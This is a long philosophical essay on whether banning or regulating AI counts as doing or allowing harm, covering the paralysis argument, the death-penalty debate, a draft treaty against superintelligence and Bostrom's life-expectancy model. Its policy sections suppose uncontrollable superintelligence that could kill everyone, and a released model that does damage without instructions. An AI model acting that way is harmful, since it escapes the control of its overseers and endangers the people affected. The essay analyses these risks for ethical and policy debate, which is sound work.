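1. Ordinary actions change who will exist. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can mean that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so that a different child is born.
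2. That child will affect other people and may have descendants who do the same. Because of your drive, some people will eventually die in car crashes that would not otherwise have happened, and others will escape crashes that would have killed them.
3. You have no reason to expect more harm than benefit from all this, or more benefit than harm.
4. The harms and benefits do not cancel out morally, because reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to benefit people.
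5. If you sit still at home, people will also die in the distant future, but you will only have allowed their deaths.
6. These remote effects matter far more in total than the ones you can foresee, so no ordinary benefit of going out can make up for them.

It follows that you should do as little as possible. To support the fourth step, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a sealed box containing two enchanted dice. You gain a dollar if you shake the box. A low roll also saves someone's life, while a high roll kills someone. Most people who accept the doctrine would say you must not shake the box, even if the two results are equally likely.

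For example, suppose that driving to the shop will eventually cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000 others, and that a death you cause counts twice as much as one you prevent or allow. Driving then scores 1,000 − 2 × 1,000, or −1,000. Staying at home scores zero, because you allow 1,000 deaths and allow 1,000 people to be saved.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion that people should sit still is absurd, and that defenders of the doctrine therefore have a problem. They think the most promising way out is to devote one's life to improving the distant future, for example by making human extinction less likely. The good one aims at is then large enough to set against the remote harms. But this would make morality extremely demanding, and many people accept the doctrine partly because it leaves them free to live their own lives.

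An obvious objection is that these remote deaths would come about through other people's choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that an arms trader should refuse to sell weapons to a brutal dictator, even though the dictator would do the killing and somebody else would sell him the weapons anyway. Another objection is that the chain of events is too tangled. They answer that if you press the button on a machine with millions of parts, knowing that a man will die as a result, you kill him, even if nobody understands how the machine works.

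Both answers leave out an important difference in what each person can expect to happen. The trader knows what the dictator will do with the weapons, and whoever presses the button knows that a man will die because of it. The driver has no more reason to expect anyone's death from going to the supermarket than from staying at home.

### Unruh's reply

The philosopher Charlotte Unruh bases a reply on people's chances of being harmed. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh, 2020), Ann endangers drivers by putting a rock on the railing of a motorway bridge, where it is likely to fall on the traffic. In another version, a rock is already lying there and Ann swaps it for an identical one. If the new rock falls and kills a driver, Ann has done harm and may have changed who dies, even though every driver was in just as much danger before the swap.

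Unruh thinks that driving to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks. For any future person, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one, so it raises nobody's risk in advance, and the reason against it is too weak to require anyone to stay home. In a later article, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh explores the view that when an act raises nobody's risk, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

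A second example is closer to the Abigail Alliance case. During an outbreak, an officer must choose between two stores of vaccine. Each contains the same share of contaminated vials, which cause the disease they should prevent. She picks the store that involves less paperwork. Her choice changes who falls ill but raises nobody's risk, and it seems permissible.

MacAskill and Mogensen had already used a case of Kamm's to argue that an act can be wrong even if it improves everyone's prospects. A town considers buying an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients inside. Everyone in the town would be more likely to survive, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh agrees, and explains that each harm has to be considered separately. The ambulance makes each resident more likely to be run over and killed, and a lower risk of dying for lack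 of treatment does not cancel that. The same applies to a company that sells a product that causes one cancer and prevents another.

Unruh's view is less convincing about Sassan, the assassin who shoots Victor while a second gunman waits. If the second gunman is certain to kill Victor should Sassan hold fire, Sassan does not raise Victor's risk of dying, yet he clearly should not shoot. Unruh suggests that we condemn such killers because in real life we can never be sure the victim would have died anyway. But Sassan's act seems just as wrong if we stipulate that Victor would have. The case is a weaker objection to her reply about the supermarket, where nobody is aiming at anyone.

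### Laws whose victims nobody can identify

If the paralysis argument is sound, a law that slows AI does harm to countless future people, because it changes who is born and what they go on to do. But a law that speeds AI up has the same kind of effect, and so does building AI. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer development to a slowdown. MacAskill and Mogensen's way of avoiding paralysis doesn't give one either. Supporters of a ban can say that they are trying to prevent human extinction, and some developers would say the same of their own work, so the two sides would have to argue about which of them is right.

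On Unruh's view, legislators may largely ignore such reshuffling, but not statistical victims. The drug ban raises each patient's risk of dying within the year from 95% to 100%, and it doesn't matter that nobody can tell which 50 would have lived. A prohibition on AI would raise people's risk in the same way if it kept developers from finding cures in time. In the earlier example, where a three-day delay adds 51,000 deaths, the added risk would be about one in 157,000 per person if everyone alive shared it equally. Because Unruh looks at each harm separately, a lower risk of an AI disaster would not cancel this added risk, though it might justify imposing it.

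One in 157,000 is a small risk, and Unruh allows people to impose small risks on others by driving or cooking with gas. She allows this because forbidding it would leave people with too little say over their own bodies and belongings. A legislature that bans AI cannot give that reason. Unruh also insists that the verdict on an act should not depend on whether we describe it as a tiny risk to each of very many people or as deaths that are almost certain.

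Unruh holds that what people may do depends on the risks beforehand, but that the compensation they owe depends on what actually happens. The rule for compensation is hard to apply when nobody learns who the victims were. After the drug ban, no family can show that its relative was among the 50. If the state wants to compensate the families of those 50, it has to pay all 1,000 families, perhaps giving each a twentieth of what it would owe for a death it was known to have caused.

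## Whether a government can plead that it only let people die: the death penalty dispute

If a government leaves AI unregulated and somebody uses it to kill, the government may plead that it killed nobody and only failed to prevent a death. The American law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule deny that governments can use this defense. They were writing about the death penalty, but they extend the argument to regulation in general. If they are right, banning AI and leaving it unregulated have to meet the same standard.

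Sunstein and Vermeule's *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005) starts from statistical studies suggesting that executions deter murder. If each execution prevents several murders, a state that refuses to execute murderers lets a larger number of innocent people die. Opponents of the death penalty can answer that the state kills when it executes someone, but only fails to prevent a killing when it doesn't. Sunstein and Vermeule think this difference doesn't matter for governments. They conclude that if the studies are right, states may be obliged to use the death penalty, not just permitted to.

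### The estimate of 18 murders per execution

Sunstein and Vermeule rely on an estimate by Hashem Dezhbakhsh and colleagues that each execution prevents 18 murders on average, based on data from 3,054 American counties between 1977 and 1996. Other researchers put the number at 14, five or three. Joanna Shepherd found a deterrent effect in only six states. In 13 others, which executed few people, the death penalty seemed to increase murder. Richard Berk reanalysed one set of data and found that the evidence became much weaker when he left out Texas, which executes more people than any other state. Sunstein and Vermeule thought this was like leaving the New York Yankees out of a study of how baseball teams win the World Series.

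These estimates have not held up. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) concluded that the research does not show whether the death penalty reduces murder, increases it or has no effect, and that nobody should base policy on that research. None of the studies took account of the prison sentences that murderers would otherwise receive, which probably differ between states that execute many people and states that execute few. The researchers also had no good evidence of how potential murderers judge the risk of execution. Even an expert would struggle to calculate that risk, because states had executed only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976. The report held that the lack of evidence about deterrence supports neither side.

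Sunstein and Vermeule allowed for doubt about whether the death penalty saves lives. They asked its opponents to suppose that it does, and to consider whether they would still object. Anyone who would still object because a state without the death penalty merely allows murders needs to show that a state can use this excuse, whatever the statistics turn out to be. The same question arises for AI, where estimates of the lives at stake are no more reliable.

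Losing the estimate of 18 lives saved per execution does weaken a fallback argument for the death penalty. Many philosophers who think killing is wrong even when it has good results make an exception if it would prevent enough deaths. Sunstein and Vermeule suggest that 18 is about enough, so the death penalty could be a duty even if killing is worse than letting die. Without a reliable estimate, nobody can say whether executions save that many.

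### Choosing between packages of laws

Sunstein and Vermeule first argue that a government can't avoid acting. They imagine officials choosing between two packages of measures against murder. Package A includes prison sentences and programmes to stop released prisoners from reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty. If B would lead to fewer deaths, officials who choose A have chosen more deaths, and can't say they did nothing, because some set of criminal laws will be in force whatever they decide.

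On this view, permitting something is also an action. If a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbour's air, it gives the factory a right to pollute. Sunstein and Vermeule also imagine an absolute monarch who wrote all the laws on murder and self-defence. When her subjects kill one another, she claims that she is as free as a private person not to get involved. They find her claim absurd, because her laws helped determine how many murders there are.

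The philosopher Adam Hosein, in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, replies that they have attacked the wrong distinction. A state acts whichever package it chooses, but it kills people only under Package B. The extra murder victims under Package A would have lived if the state had chosen differently, but that isn't enough to show that the state killed them. Suppose five people are drowning, and a driver can reach them in time only by running over an injured man lying in the road. If she stops, the five drown. They would have lived if she had driven on, but she has not killed them.

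The law professor Youngjae Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* (2011), agrees with Sunstein and Vermeule that the difference between act and omission is useless for judging governments, but argues that the difference between doing and allowing still matters. Lee applies their view to Congress's 1995 repeal of the national speed limits, to which one study attributes 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years. Sunstein and Vermeule seem committed to saying that the federal government killed those people.

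This reply succeeds. The monarch's excuse is absurd because she has a duty to protect her subjects, and we can condemn her for neglecting it without calling her a murderer. Likewise, a parliament that votes down an AI safety law has acted, but it has not necessarily done whatever harm the law would have prevented.

### The cost of rights

The second argument comes from an earlier book, *The Cost of Rights* (1999), by Stephen Holmes and Sunstein. They point out that a state needs work and money to avoid harming people, just as it does to protect them from criminals, though people often assume that avoiding harm only requires holding back. To avoid imprisoning innocent people, a state needs rules for arrests and trials, officials who check that the police follow them, and some means of forcing the police to comply. To avoid mistreating prisoners, it has to supervise the guards. Holmes and Sunstein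 conclude that the duty not to harm people and the duty to protect them do not really differ.

Hosein answers with a driver whose car has accidentally mounted the pavement and is heading for a pedestrian. If the driver fails to turn the wheel, he kills the pedestrian, even though avoiding the death requires him to act and he might have to wreck the car against a wall. In the same way, a state that imprisons an innocent man does harm to him, however much it would have cost to find out that he was innocent.

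The reply is convincing, and it affects how a state should spend money on AI. Suppose a government has only enough inspectors to test either the AI systems its police use or those private companies sell, and each group would injure the same number of people if left untested. On Hosein's view, the government should generally test its own systems first, because it would be doing the harm they caused.

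### Harms that other people choose to cause

Sunstein and Vermeule also argue that a government is never a mere bystander to murder, because the penalties it sets partly influence whether people decide to kill. Hosein replies that many institutions affect who gets killed, including churches, banks and sports clubs. A higher tax on cigarettes, for example, leads some people to change shops or jobs, and a few of them will meet a murderer as a result. If I trip a woman by mistake at an airport, and someone murders her while she waits for the next flight, I have helped to bring about her death, but I haven't killed her, because the murderer's own choice came between my tripping her and her death.

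According to Hosein, others share responsibility for a killing only if they are involved in particular ways, such as encouraging the killer or deliberately supplying the means, as the government of Sudan did when it armed the Janjaweed militia for raids in Darfur. A state is not involved in such a way merely because it lacks the most effective penalty for murder.

This defence also covers a state that leaves AI alone. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, their choice comes between the state's inaction and the patients' deaths. If a developer carelessly releases a model that does damage without anyone's instructions, the developer's choice comes between the inaction and the damage. Hosein's comparison with seat belts fits AI less well. He notes that a state that doesn't require seat belts is less responsible for the resulting deaths partly because people can choose to wear them.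 Bystanders harmed by an AI system usually have no such choice.

The defence does not cover a ban, because a laboratory that the state orders to stop looking for Rosa's cure acts no more independently than the subordinate who carried out Elizabeth I's sentence on Mary, Queen of Scots.

Hosein also considers a more difficult version of the argument. States restrict what people may do to protect themselves. If you tie a man's hands so that he can't defend himself against an attacker with a baseball bat, you share responsibility for his broken legs. The state may seem to be in the same position when it forbids a mother to take her child from an abusive father who has custody, and then fails to protect the child.

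Hosein first answers that failing to stop a danger you helped create is still not as bad as killing, as Hanna's poisoned teapot also suggests. If the five people in the water are drowning because you gave a villain the harpoon that sank their raft, you are still not allowed to run over the man in the road to save them. Hosein also argues that a state, unlike the person who ties the man's hands, may restrict self-defence because everyone is safer when one impartial body enforces people's rights. If the restrictions are fair, the state has not wronged the people who suffer because of them.

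Hosein's second answer is weaker for AI. Suppose people living near a data centre believe that the model inside could kill them. The state forbids them to break in and switch it off, and will arrest them if they try. That is fair if the state investigates the danger itself and deals with it. If it does neither, the neighbours have given up their means of defence and received no protection from this threat in return. The first answer still applies, so the state has not done the harm if the model kills them. But it had a stronger duty to prevent their deaths than an onlooker would have.

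### Not forbidding and authorising

Hosein holds that failing to forbid something is not enough to authorise it, especially when the state holds back out of respect for people's rights. He asserts this more than he argues for it, but ordinary examples support him. Many countries have no law against adultery, and nobody thinks their governments have authorised it. If he is right, a state does not give developers a right to endanger people merely by having no AI laws, even if a court that fails to stop a factory does give it a right to pollute.

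The factory case is different because the court has told the neighbour that she has no claim. A state with no special law on AI usually hasn't ruled out claims in this way. People can still sue a company whose carelessness injures them, and prosecutors can still charge someone who uses AI to kill. The state would go much further towards authorising the harm if it made AI companies immune from such lawsuits. Sunstein and Vermeule are also right that a prohibition means little if the penalties are trivial, as they would be if a state fined developers a few dollars for each death.

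### The duty to protect citizens

Sunstein and Vermeule's last argument is that governments, unlike strangers, have a duty to protect people. Lawyers often treat an omission as an action when someone had a duty to act, such as a parent who fails to feed a child. By this reasoning, a state that could prevent murders but doesn't would be as guilty as one that kills.

Hosein thinks that even people with such a duty do something worse when they harm than when they fail to help. He borrows a case from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. A father poisons his eight-year-old son to collect on a life insurance policy. Suppose the mother, who had no part in this, has an antidote but withholds it to collect on a policy of her own. Both parents are guilty of something terrible, but Moore and Hosein think the father is more to blame.

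Hosein also argues that a duty to protect someone gives you extra reason both to help them and not to harm them. A bodyguard fails in his duty if he lets someone punch his employer or punches his employer himself. Since the duty strengthens both reasons, Hosein concludes that it should not change the balance between them.

Lee disagrees. In one of his adaptations of William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a wartime prison camp offers to free Sophie's five children if she shoots another prisoner, Bruno, who murdered her husband and was never punished. If she refuses, the children may well die in the camp. Lee suspects that her duty to protect them may outweigh her duty not to kill Bruno. He thinks the difference between doing and allowing harm matters most between strangers, and that a state and its citizens are not strangers.

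Lee also denies that a duty to protect someone adds a reason not to harm them. In Lee's comparison, if I owe you money and steal from you, I have broken the rule against stealing but have not yet failed to repay my debt. The comparison is poor because a debt is a duty to hand over a certain sum, while a bodyguard has to protect his client from every danger, including himself.

Hosein is therefore probably right that the duty strengthens both the reason not to kill and the reason to save, but his conclusion does not follow. Suppose the reason not to kill a stranger has a weight of 3 and the reason to save one has a weight of 1. If a special duty adds 2 to each, the weights become 5 and 3, so killing goes from three times as hard to justify as letting die to only 5/3 times as hard. The ratio would stay at three only if the duty multiplied both weights by the same number, and Hosein gives no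 reason to think it does. Lee may then be right that the distinction counts for less when a state deals with its own citizens, though Moore's case suggests that it still counts for something.

A state's duty to its own citizens also doesn't allow it to treat foreigners as it likes. Hosein argues that you can't acquire a duty to give away what isn't yours. If I promise you somebody else's iPod in exchange for theatre tickets, I have no more right to take the iPod than I had before. Police who have promised to protect a witness may not kill an innocent bystander to do so. If a country with many AI companies bans their research, patients abroad may lose cures. The country's promise to keep its own people safe does not make that loss easier to justify.

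### Steiker's reply

Carol Steiker, a law professor who opposes the death penalty, replied in the same issue of the law review with *No, capital punishment is not morally required* (2005). She does not dispute that governments are a special kind of moral agent, but she argues that Sunstein and Vermeule take a point that works for regulation and wrongly apply it to criminal justice.

One reason is that a state that executes someone kills on purpose, while a state that doesn't execute murderers at most knows that more murders will follow. Steiker compares the second state to a mother who fails to protect her child from a violent boyfriend, who then murders the child. The mother had a duty to act and may be guilty of a serious crime, but her failure is not intentional murder. Another reason is that an execution is a punishment, which can be unjust in ways that other killings are not. For example,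 it may be out of proportion to the crime, or courts may impose it more readily on some groups than on others.

Steiker adds that Sunstein and Vermeule's argument has no natural limit. If only the number of deaths matters, a state might have to torture murderers or harm their innocent relatives if that deterred enough people. *Killing in Good Conscience*, another reply to the original article, argues that the same logic would justify other injustices by the state.

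Against Steiker's first reason, Lee argues that killing someone on purpose can be worse than knowingly allowing one death without being worse than allowing several. It is worse to burn a Picasso on purpose than to lose one through carelessness, but the owner of 20 Picassos might still be right to burn one if that were the only way to save the other 19. Lee would instead defend the limits on punishment by arguing that the state forbids everyone else to punish, and in return may punish people only when it has proved their guilt, and no more than they deserve.

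None of this makes an AI ban harder to justify. Neither a government that bans AI nor one that leaves it alone aims at the resulting deaths of patients or accidents. A ban is also not a punishment, although the state may punish people who break it. Like a quarantine, it can be fair to people who are guilty of nothing. AI law is a form of regulation, and Steiker accepts much of what Sunstein and Vermeule say about regulation. Someone could therefore reject the death penalty for her reasons and still think that a state should judge AI laws by their results. Anyone who wants to reject that view of AI laws needs Hosein's replies.

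### Comparing a ban, a licence and silence

Suppose a government can ban a kind of medical AI, license it, or pass no law on it. Licensing would keep the most dangerous systems off the market but also delay some useful ones. The table gives invented figures for the deaths the government expects.

| Policy | Deaths from AI | Deaths AI would have prevented | Total | Total if prevented rescues count double |
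|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Licence | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 90,000 |

If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, the government should compare the total deaths under each policy, and the ban is best. The ban needs no stronger justification than the other two policies, and a government that passes no law can't excuse itself by saying that it only allowed the 60,000 deaths. They would also count effects other than deaths. They point out that building a large road predictably kills some of the workers and may still be worth it.

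If the distinction applies to states, it matters which policy does harm. A ban comes closest to doing harm, because it prevents laboratories from rescuing people. A government that passes no law allows harm. A licensing system prevents some rescues when it refuses or delays a licence, and allows some accidents when it grants one. If prevented rescues count twice as much as allowed accidents, passing no law is best and the ban is worst.

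Counting prevented rescues double is an illustration, since no philosopher has shown what the right weight is. With these figures, the ban is best if a prevented rescue counts less than 1.2 times as much as a death the state allows. Licensing is best between 1.2 and 1.5, and passing no law is best above 1.5. A fairly small disagreement about the weight can therefore reverse the decision. If Lee is right that the distinction weakens when a state deals with its own citizens, the weight is lower and restrictions are easier to justify.

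A state that licenses an AI system is better compared to an examiner who properly passes a learner driver. If the driver later kills someone, the examiner has not killed that person. But an examiner who knew that the driver was nearly blind would share responsibility for the death, and so would a regulator that licensed a system it knew to be dangerous. Some people would say that a licence makes the state responsible for whatever the licensed company does. If the state did all the harm that licensed systems cause, however, those 30,000 deaths would count double as well. Licensing would then score 100,000, the worst result of all, and a government could improve its moral position by dismissing its inspectors.

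### When the state buys or funds the AI

If the state uses the AI itself, it can't plead that it only allowed the harm. Suppose a public hospital buys a system that sets drug doses, and the system gives a patient a fatal overdose. The hospital has killed the patient, even though a private company built the system. Sunstein and Vermeule ask whether it would matter if an executioner were a volunteer rather than a government employee. It surely wouldn't, because he would still be carrying out the state's orders.

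Funding is harder to judge because it depends on what the state knows and what the money is for. The government of Sudan armed a militia to carry out raids. A ministry that pays for antibiotic research, which terrorists later misuse to make a weapon, has done nothing comparable. A government that pays a company to build a model which its own experts think nobody can control is somewhere in between, because it doesn't want anyone to die but is knowingly paying for the danger.

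Like the person who supplied the harpoon, such a government has a stronger duty to prevent the harm than one that merely failed to regulate. It also has an easier first step, because it can withdraw its own funding before it considers forbidding anyone else to continue.

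## A worldwide ban on superintelligence

If one country bans AI research, laboratories elsewhere can still look for Rosa's cure. A worldwide ban would stop them too. Supporters want such a ban for superintelligence because they fear that nobody could control it and that it might kill everyone. Opponents answer that the ban would itself kill people by blocking cures that only superintelligence could find in time.

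### What the proposals would forbid

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. On the book's website they offer *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Countries that joined would promise not to build it and to stop anyone in their territory from building it.

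Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers could use up to 10²² of these without asking anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to report their plans to a new international agency, which could monitor the training and order a pause. Anything above 10²⁴ would be illegal. That limit is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the draft, took about three times as much. People could keep using models from before the treaty but could retrain them only to a limited extent. The agency could also ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

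To enforce these limits, countries would move every large group of AI chips into facilities that the agency monitors with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. "Large" means more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would punish people who did banned research. If a country tried to build superintelligence, the others would normally start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres, even if it had never signed the treaty. The treaty has no end date. A country could leave after a year's notice, but would have to give up its large groups of chips. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless seem to want humanity to build superintelligence after a very long delay.

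The draft would leave small models unrestricted, and the agency's council could allow larger ones for medical technology or self-driving cars by a two-thirds vote. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since drafted a version for the United States and China to sign first. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), this version expressly permits research on narrow uses of AI such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

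The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists backers as different as Hinton, a pioneer of AI, and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

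The Statement contains no limit on computation and no means of enforcement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, explains that its supporters favour controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denies that it is a ban "in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. As he describes it, the Statement resembles the rule that a company must show a drug to be safe before selling it, but that rule lets companies develop and test the drug first, while the Statement would stop development itself. It is hard to see how scientists could agree that a system is safe if nobody may build one to test.

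If Rosa's cure depends on a general model slightly better than today's, the draft treaty would probably block it, but the Statement would not. Both would block a cure that depends on superintelligence.

### The charge that a ban kills

In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that AI could deal with many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. Andreessen added that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) also quotes this, but objects by asking whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and by asking about the lives that AI might end. The first objection is weaker now, since the draft treaty would stop new general models that scientists could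 use.

Andreessen's charge is too broad. If any slowdown is murder, Anthropic committed murder when it started training a model six weeks late. Murder also normally involves killing on purpose, and people who want to ban superintelligence do not want patients to die.

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, put the charge more carefully in a 2026 online discussion of Bostrom's paper. In his view, someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint from saving your life has harmed you, and a government does the same if it forces AI companies to stop speeding up medicine. Unlike Andreessen, he accepts that someone who chooses not to advance medicine is in a different position.

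Another participant replied with the example of a scientist who is forced to retire. This harms the scientist, the participant argued, but not the people her later discoveries would have saved. Those people cannot sue, whereas someone with cancer can sue the factory whose chemicals caused it. They have no right to the scientist's work, unless public money has already paid for it. And when they die, most people will blame the disease. The participant also objected to the word "harm", because a policy that does harm needs a stronger justification than one that fails to prevent it. Saying that regulation would "cause grave harm" therefore shifts the burden of proof onto its supporters before anyone has shown that it does harm in that sense.

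Barnett answered that he was asking whether the deaths are harms we should try to prevent, not whether anyone could sue over them. His critic then conceded that people who die are harmed, but said the disease was responsible rather than the regulator.

Barnett's answer is true but does not settle the dispute. A death from cancer is a harm to the patient even if nobody could have prevented it, so we cannot conclude that a government did the harm just because the death is one. His critic is right about the burden of proof but understates how wrong forced retirement can be. Suppose the scientist has finished the cure and is carrying the only dose to Rosa when a gunman stops her. Stopping her is as bad as stopping the surgeon. Now suppose the gunman instead forces her to retire a year before she would have found the cure. He has still prevented Rosa's rescue, although he could hardly have known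 it and the scientist had promised Rosa nothing.

The gunman uses force in both cases, so force alone cannot explain why the surgeon's case seems worse than the early retirement. How close the rescue is also matters, as does whether the rescuer has a particular patient in mind. By these standards, a ban on superintelligence is more like the early retirement, though a government, unlike the gunman, cannot claim ignorance.

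Some estimates of how many people a ban would kill are also too high. One opponent of a pause wrote that delaying major medical discoveries by ten years could contribute to around a billion early deaths. But at the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years from all causes, and AI would not prevent all of those deaths.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

Bostrom's own argument does not depend on calling a ban murder. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette some critics suggest. Without the operation, the patient can expect to die within months. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she will live for many more years. Similarly, he argues, everyone alive today will die, most within a few decades, unless medicine improves enormously, and superintelligence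 could bring that improvement.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, because 1 ÷ 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if

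(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%. By this calculation, a permanent ban shortens people's lives on average unless superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised people's remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. It would also fall if medicine improved without superintelligence. If narrow medical AI, which both proposals allow, raised remaining life expectancy to 700 years, superintelligence would be worth building only if its risk were below 50%. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting much longer, but he does not estimate how likely one is.

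Bostrom also acknowledges that the model counts only people alive today, not the future generations who would never exist if everyone died. Another limit he notes is that it treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, although few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. His later models account for this reluctance and for progress in safety research, and their results often favour a short pause before release. He says that none of the models supports a particular policy by itself, because nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives.

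Bostrom has further worries about an international ban. If countries enforced it strictly, nobody could develop advanced AI anywhere, so the ban could become permanent even if nobody had intended that. Strict enforcement might also lead towards a worldwide totalitarian system. If countries enforced it loosely, development could continue in secret or in the countries least willing to cooperate.

Barnett's critic praised Bostrom for writing about the "cost" of delay instead of its "harm". Bostrom does mostly use "cost", but he never says that he chose the word deliberately or explains why, and he warns in the abstract that badly run pauses "could do more harm than good". His calculation would come out the same with either word, because someone who dies waiting for a cure loses the same number of years whether a government killed her or let her die.

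The calculation also treats deaths that superintelligence would cause like deaths from old age. The doctrine of doing and allowing would give more weight to deaths that the builders caused. Someone whom superintelligence kills loses 40 years, and someone who survives gains 1,360. If a year taken by killing counts as much as *w* years gained, building it is justified only if

(1 − *x*) × 1,360 > *w* × 40 × *x*.

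The limit is 97% again with *w* = 1, but falls to 77% with *w* = 10 and 25% with *w* = 100. The doctrine therefore lowers the acceptable risk, but if people could live for 1,400 years, the limit stays high unless *w* is very large.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes the calculation itself. He is alive today and cares about future generations, but Bostrom's model leaves that preference out. Bostrom has said that he is leaving future generations for later work, but Häggström holds him responsible for publishing this half of the argument first. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Overruling them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalistic.

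Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, though not of everyone, since that requirement would amount to a ban. The omission is a serious gap in the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon who thinks an operation will lengthen a patient's life still needs her consent.

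### How the main tests classify the ban

Suppose a country that has joined the treaty orders a laboratory to stop training a model that would have led to Rosa's cure. In a second case, officials seize a finished dose of the cure that a hospital has set aside for her. The table shows how each test classifies the state's part in her death, and whether it matters that the cure does not exist yet.

| Test | Seizing Rosa's dose | Banning the research | Reason for the verdict on the ban | Does the verdict change? |
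|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Allowing | Allowing | The state neither starts the disease nor keeps it going | No |
| Quinn | Doing | Doing | The state's most direct contribution is an action: forcing the laboratory to stop | No |
| McMahan | Doing | Unclear | The state did not provide the help, but there is no finished barrier for it to remove | **Yes** |
| Woollard | Doing | Allowing | Rosa's only claim to the model is that she needs it | **Yes** |
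| Hanser | Preventing rescue | Preventing rescue | The state stops others from saving her, using computers it does not own | No |
| Hall | Denying her a resource that is hers | Denying a resource that may not be hers | Nobody has yet given her a right to the cure, and fair rules might forbid the research | **Yes, in seriousness** |

McMahan's account would give strange results if it treated an unfinished barrier very differently from a finished one. An enemy who pulls away the firefighter's net kills the man who has jumped. If the enemy instead tackles the firefighter a minute earlier, before the net is up, it would be odd to say that he merely lets the man die. The natural extension of McMahan's test counts both acts as doing harm, and it would count the ban as doing harm too.

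In Woollard's case, the verdict changes because nobody has set the cure aside for Rosa, not because the cure is unfinished. If a laboratory had promised her the first dose and was about to make it, the state would do harm by stopping the work. A laboratory that hopes superintelligence will cure cancer has not promised anyone a dose.

A government that orders a company to pause usually lacks both of Kamm's excuses for letting someone die. With superintelligence, the excuse that helping would impose on the agent may partly apply. If a laboratory's work could kill everyone, leaving it alone imposes a danger on the officials who might stop it and on everyone they represent.

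The table covers only deaths from disease. If a country bombed a data centre to enforce the treaty and killed the technicians inside, it would be doing harm on all of these tests. Under the draft, countries are to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", subject to the needs of the mission. A government that only ended its own research programme would be withdrawing its own help, so the same treaty could lead some governments to allow deaths and others to kill.

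### Stopping a dangerous rescuer

The main defence of a ban is that, although it would stop rescuers, these rescuers are dangerous. The driver in *Doing, Allowing, and the State* may not run over the injured man to save the five who are drowning, and Hosein thinks a police officer or firefighter on duty may not do so either. If the driver tries to do it anyway, it seems that you may block the road, even though the five will drown, because they were not entitled to a rescue that kills somebody else.

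Comparing deaths alone would give the wrong answer here. By that comparison, you would have to let the driver pass, because doing so allows him to kill one man, while blocking the road prevents five rescues. Counting each prevented rescue double would make the case for letting him through even stronger. That double weight made the ban the worst policy in the earlier comparison of a ban, a licence and no law. But the weight is too high for rescues that a developer has no right to attempt, so we first have to ask whether the developer may go ahead.

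Suppose the driver might kill the man in the road, but is certain to save the five if he drives. Let the *weight* of a killing be the number of allowed deaths that equal one killing. On a simple view that multiplies harms by their chances, driving is wrong if this weight times the chance of killing the man is more than five.

| Chance of killing the bystander | Expected bystander deaths | Driving is wrong if a killing has a weight above |
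|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 500 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 5.6 |

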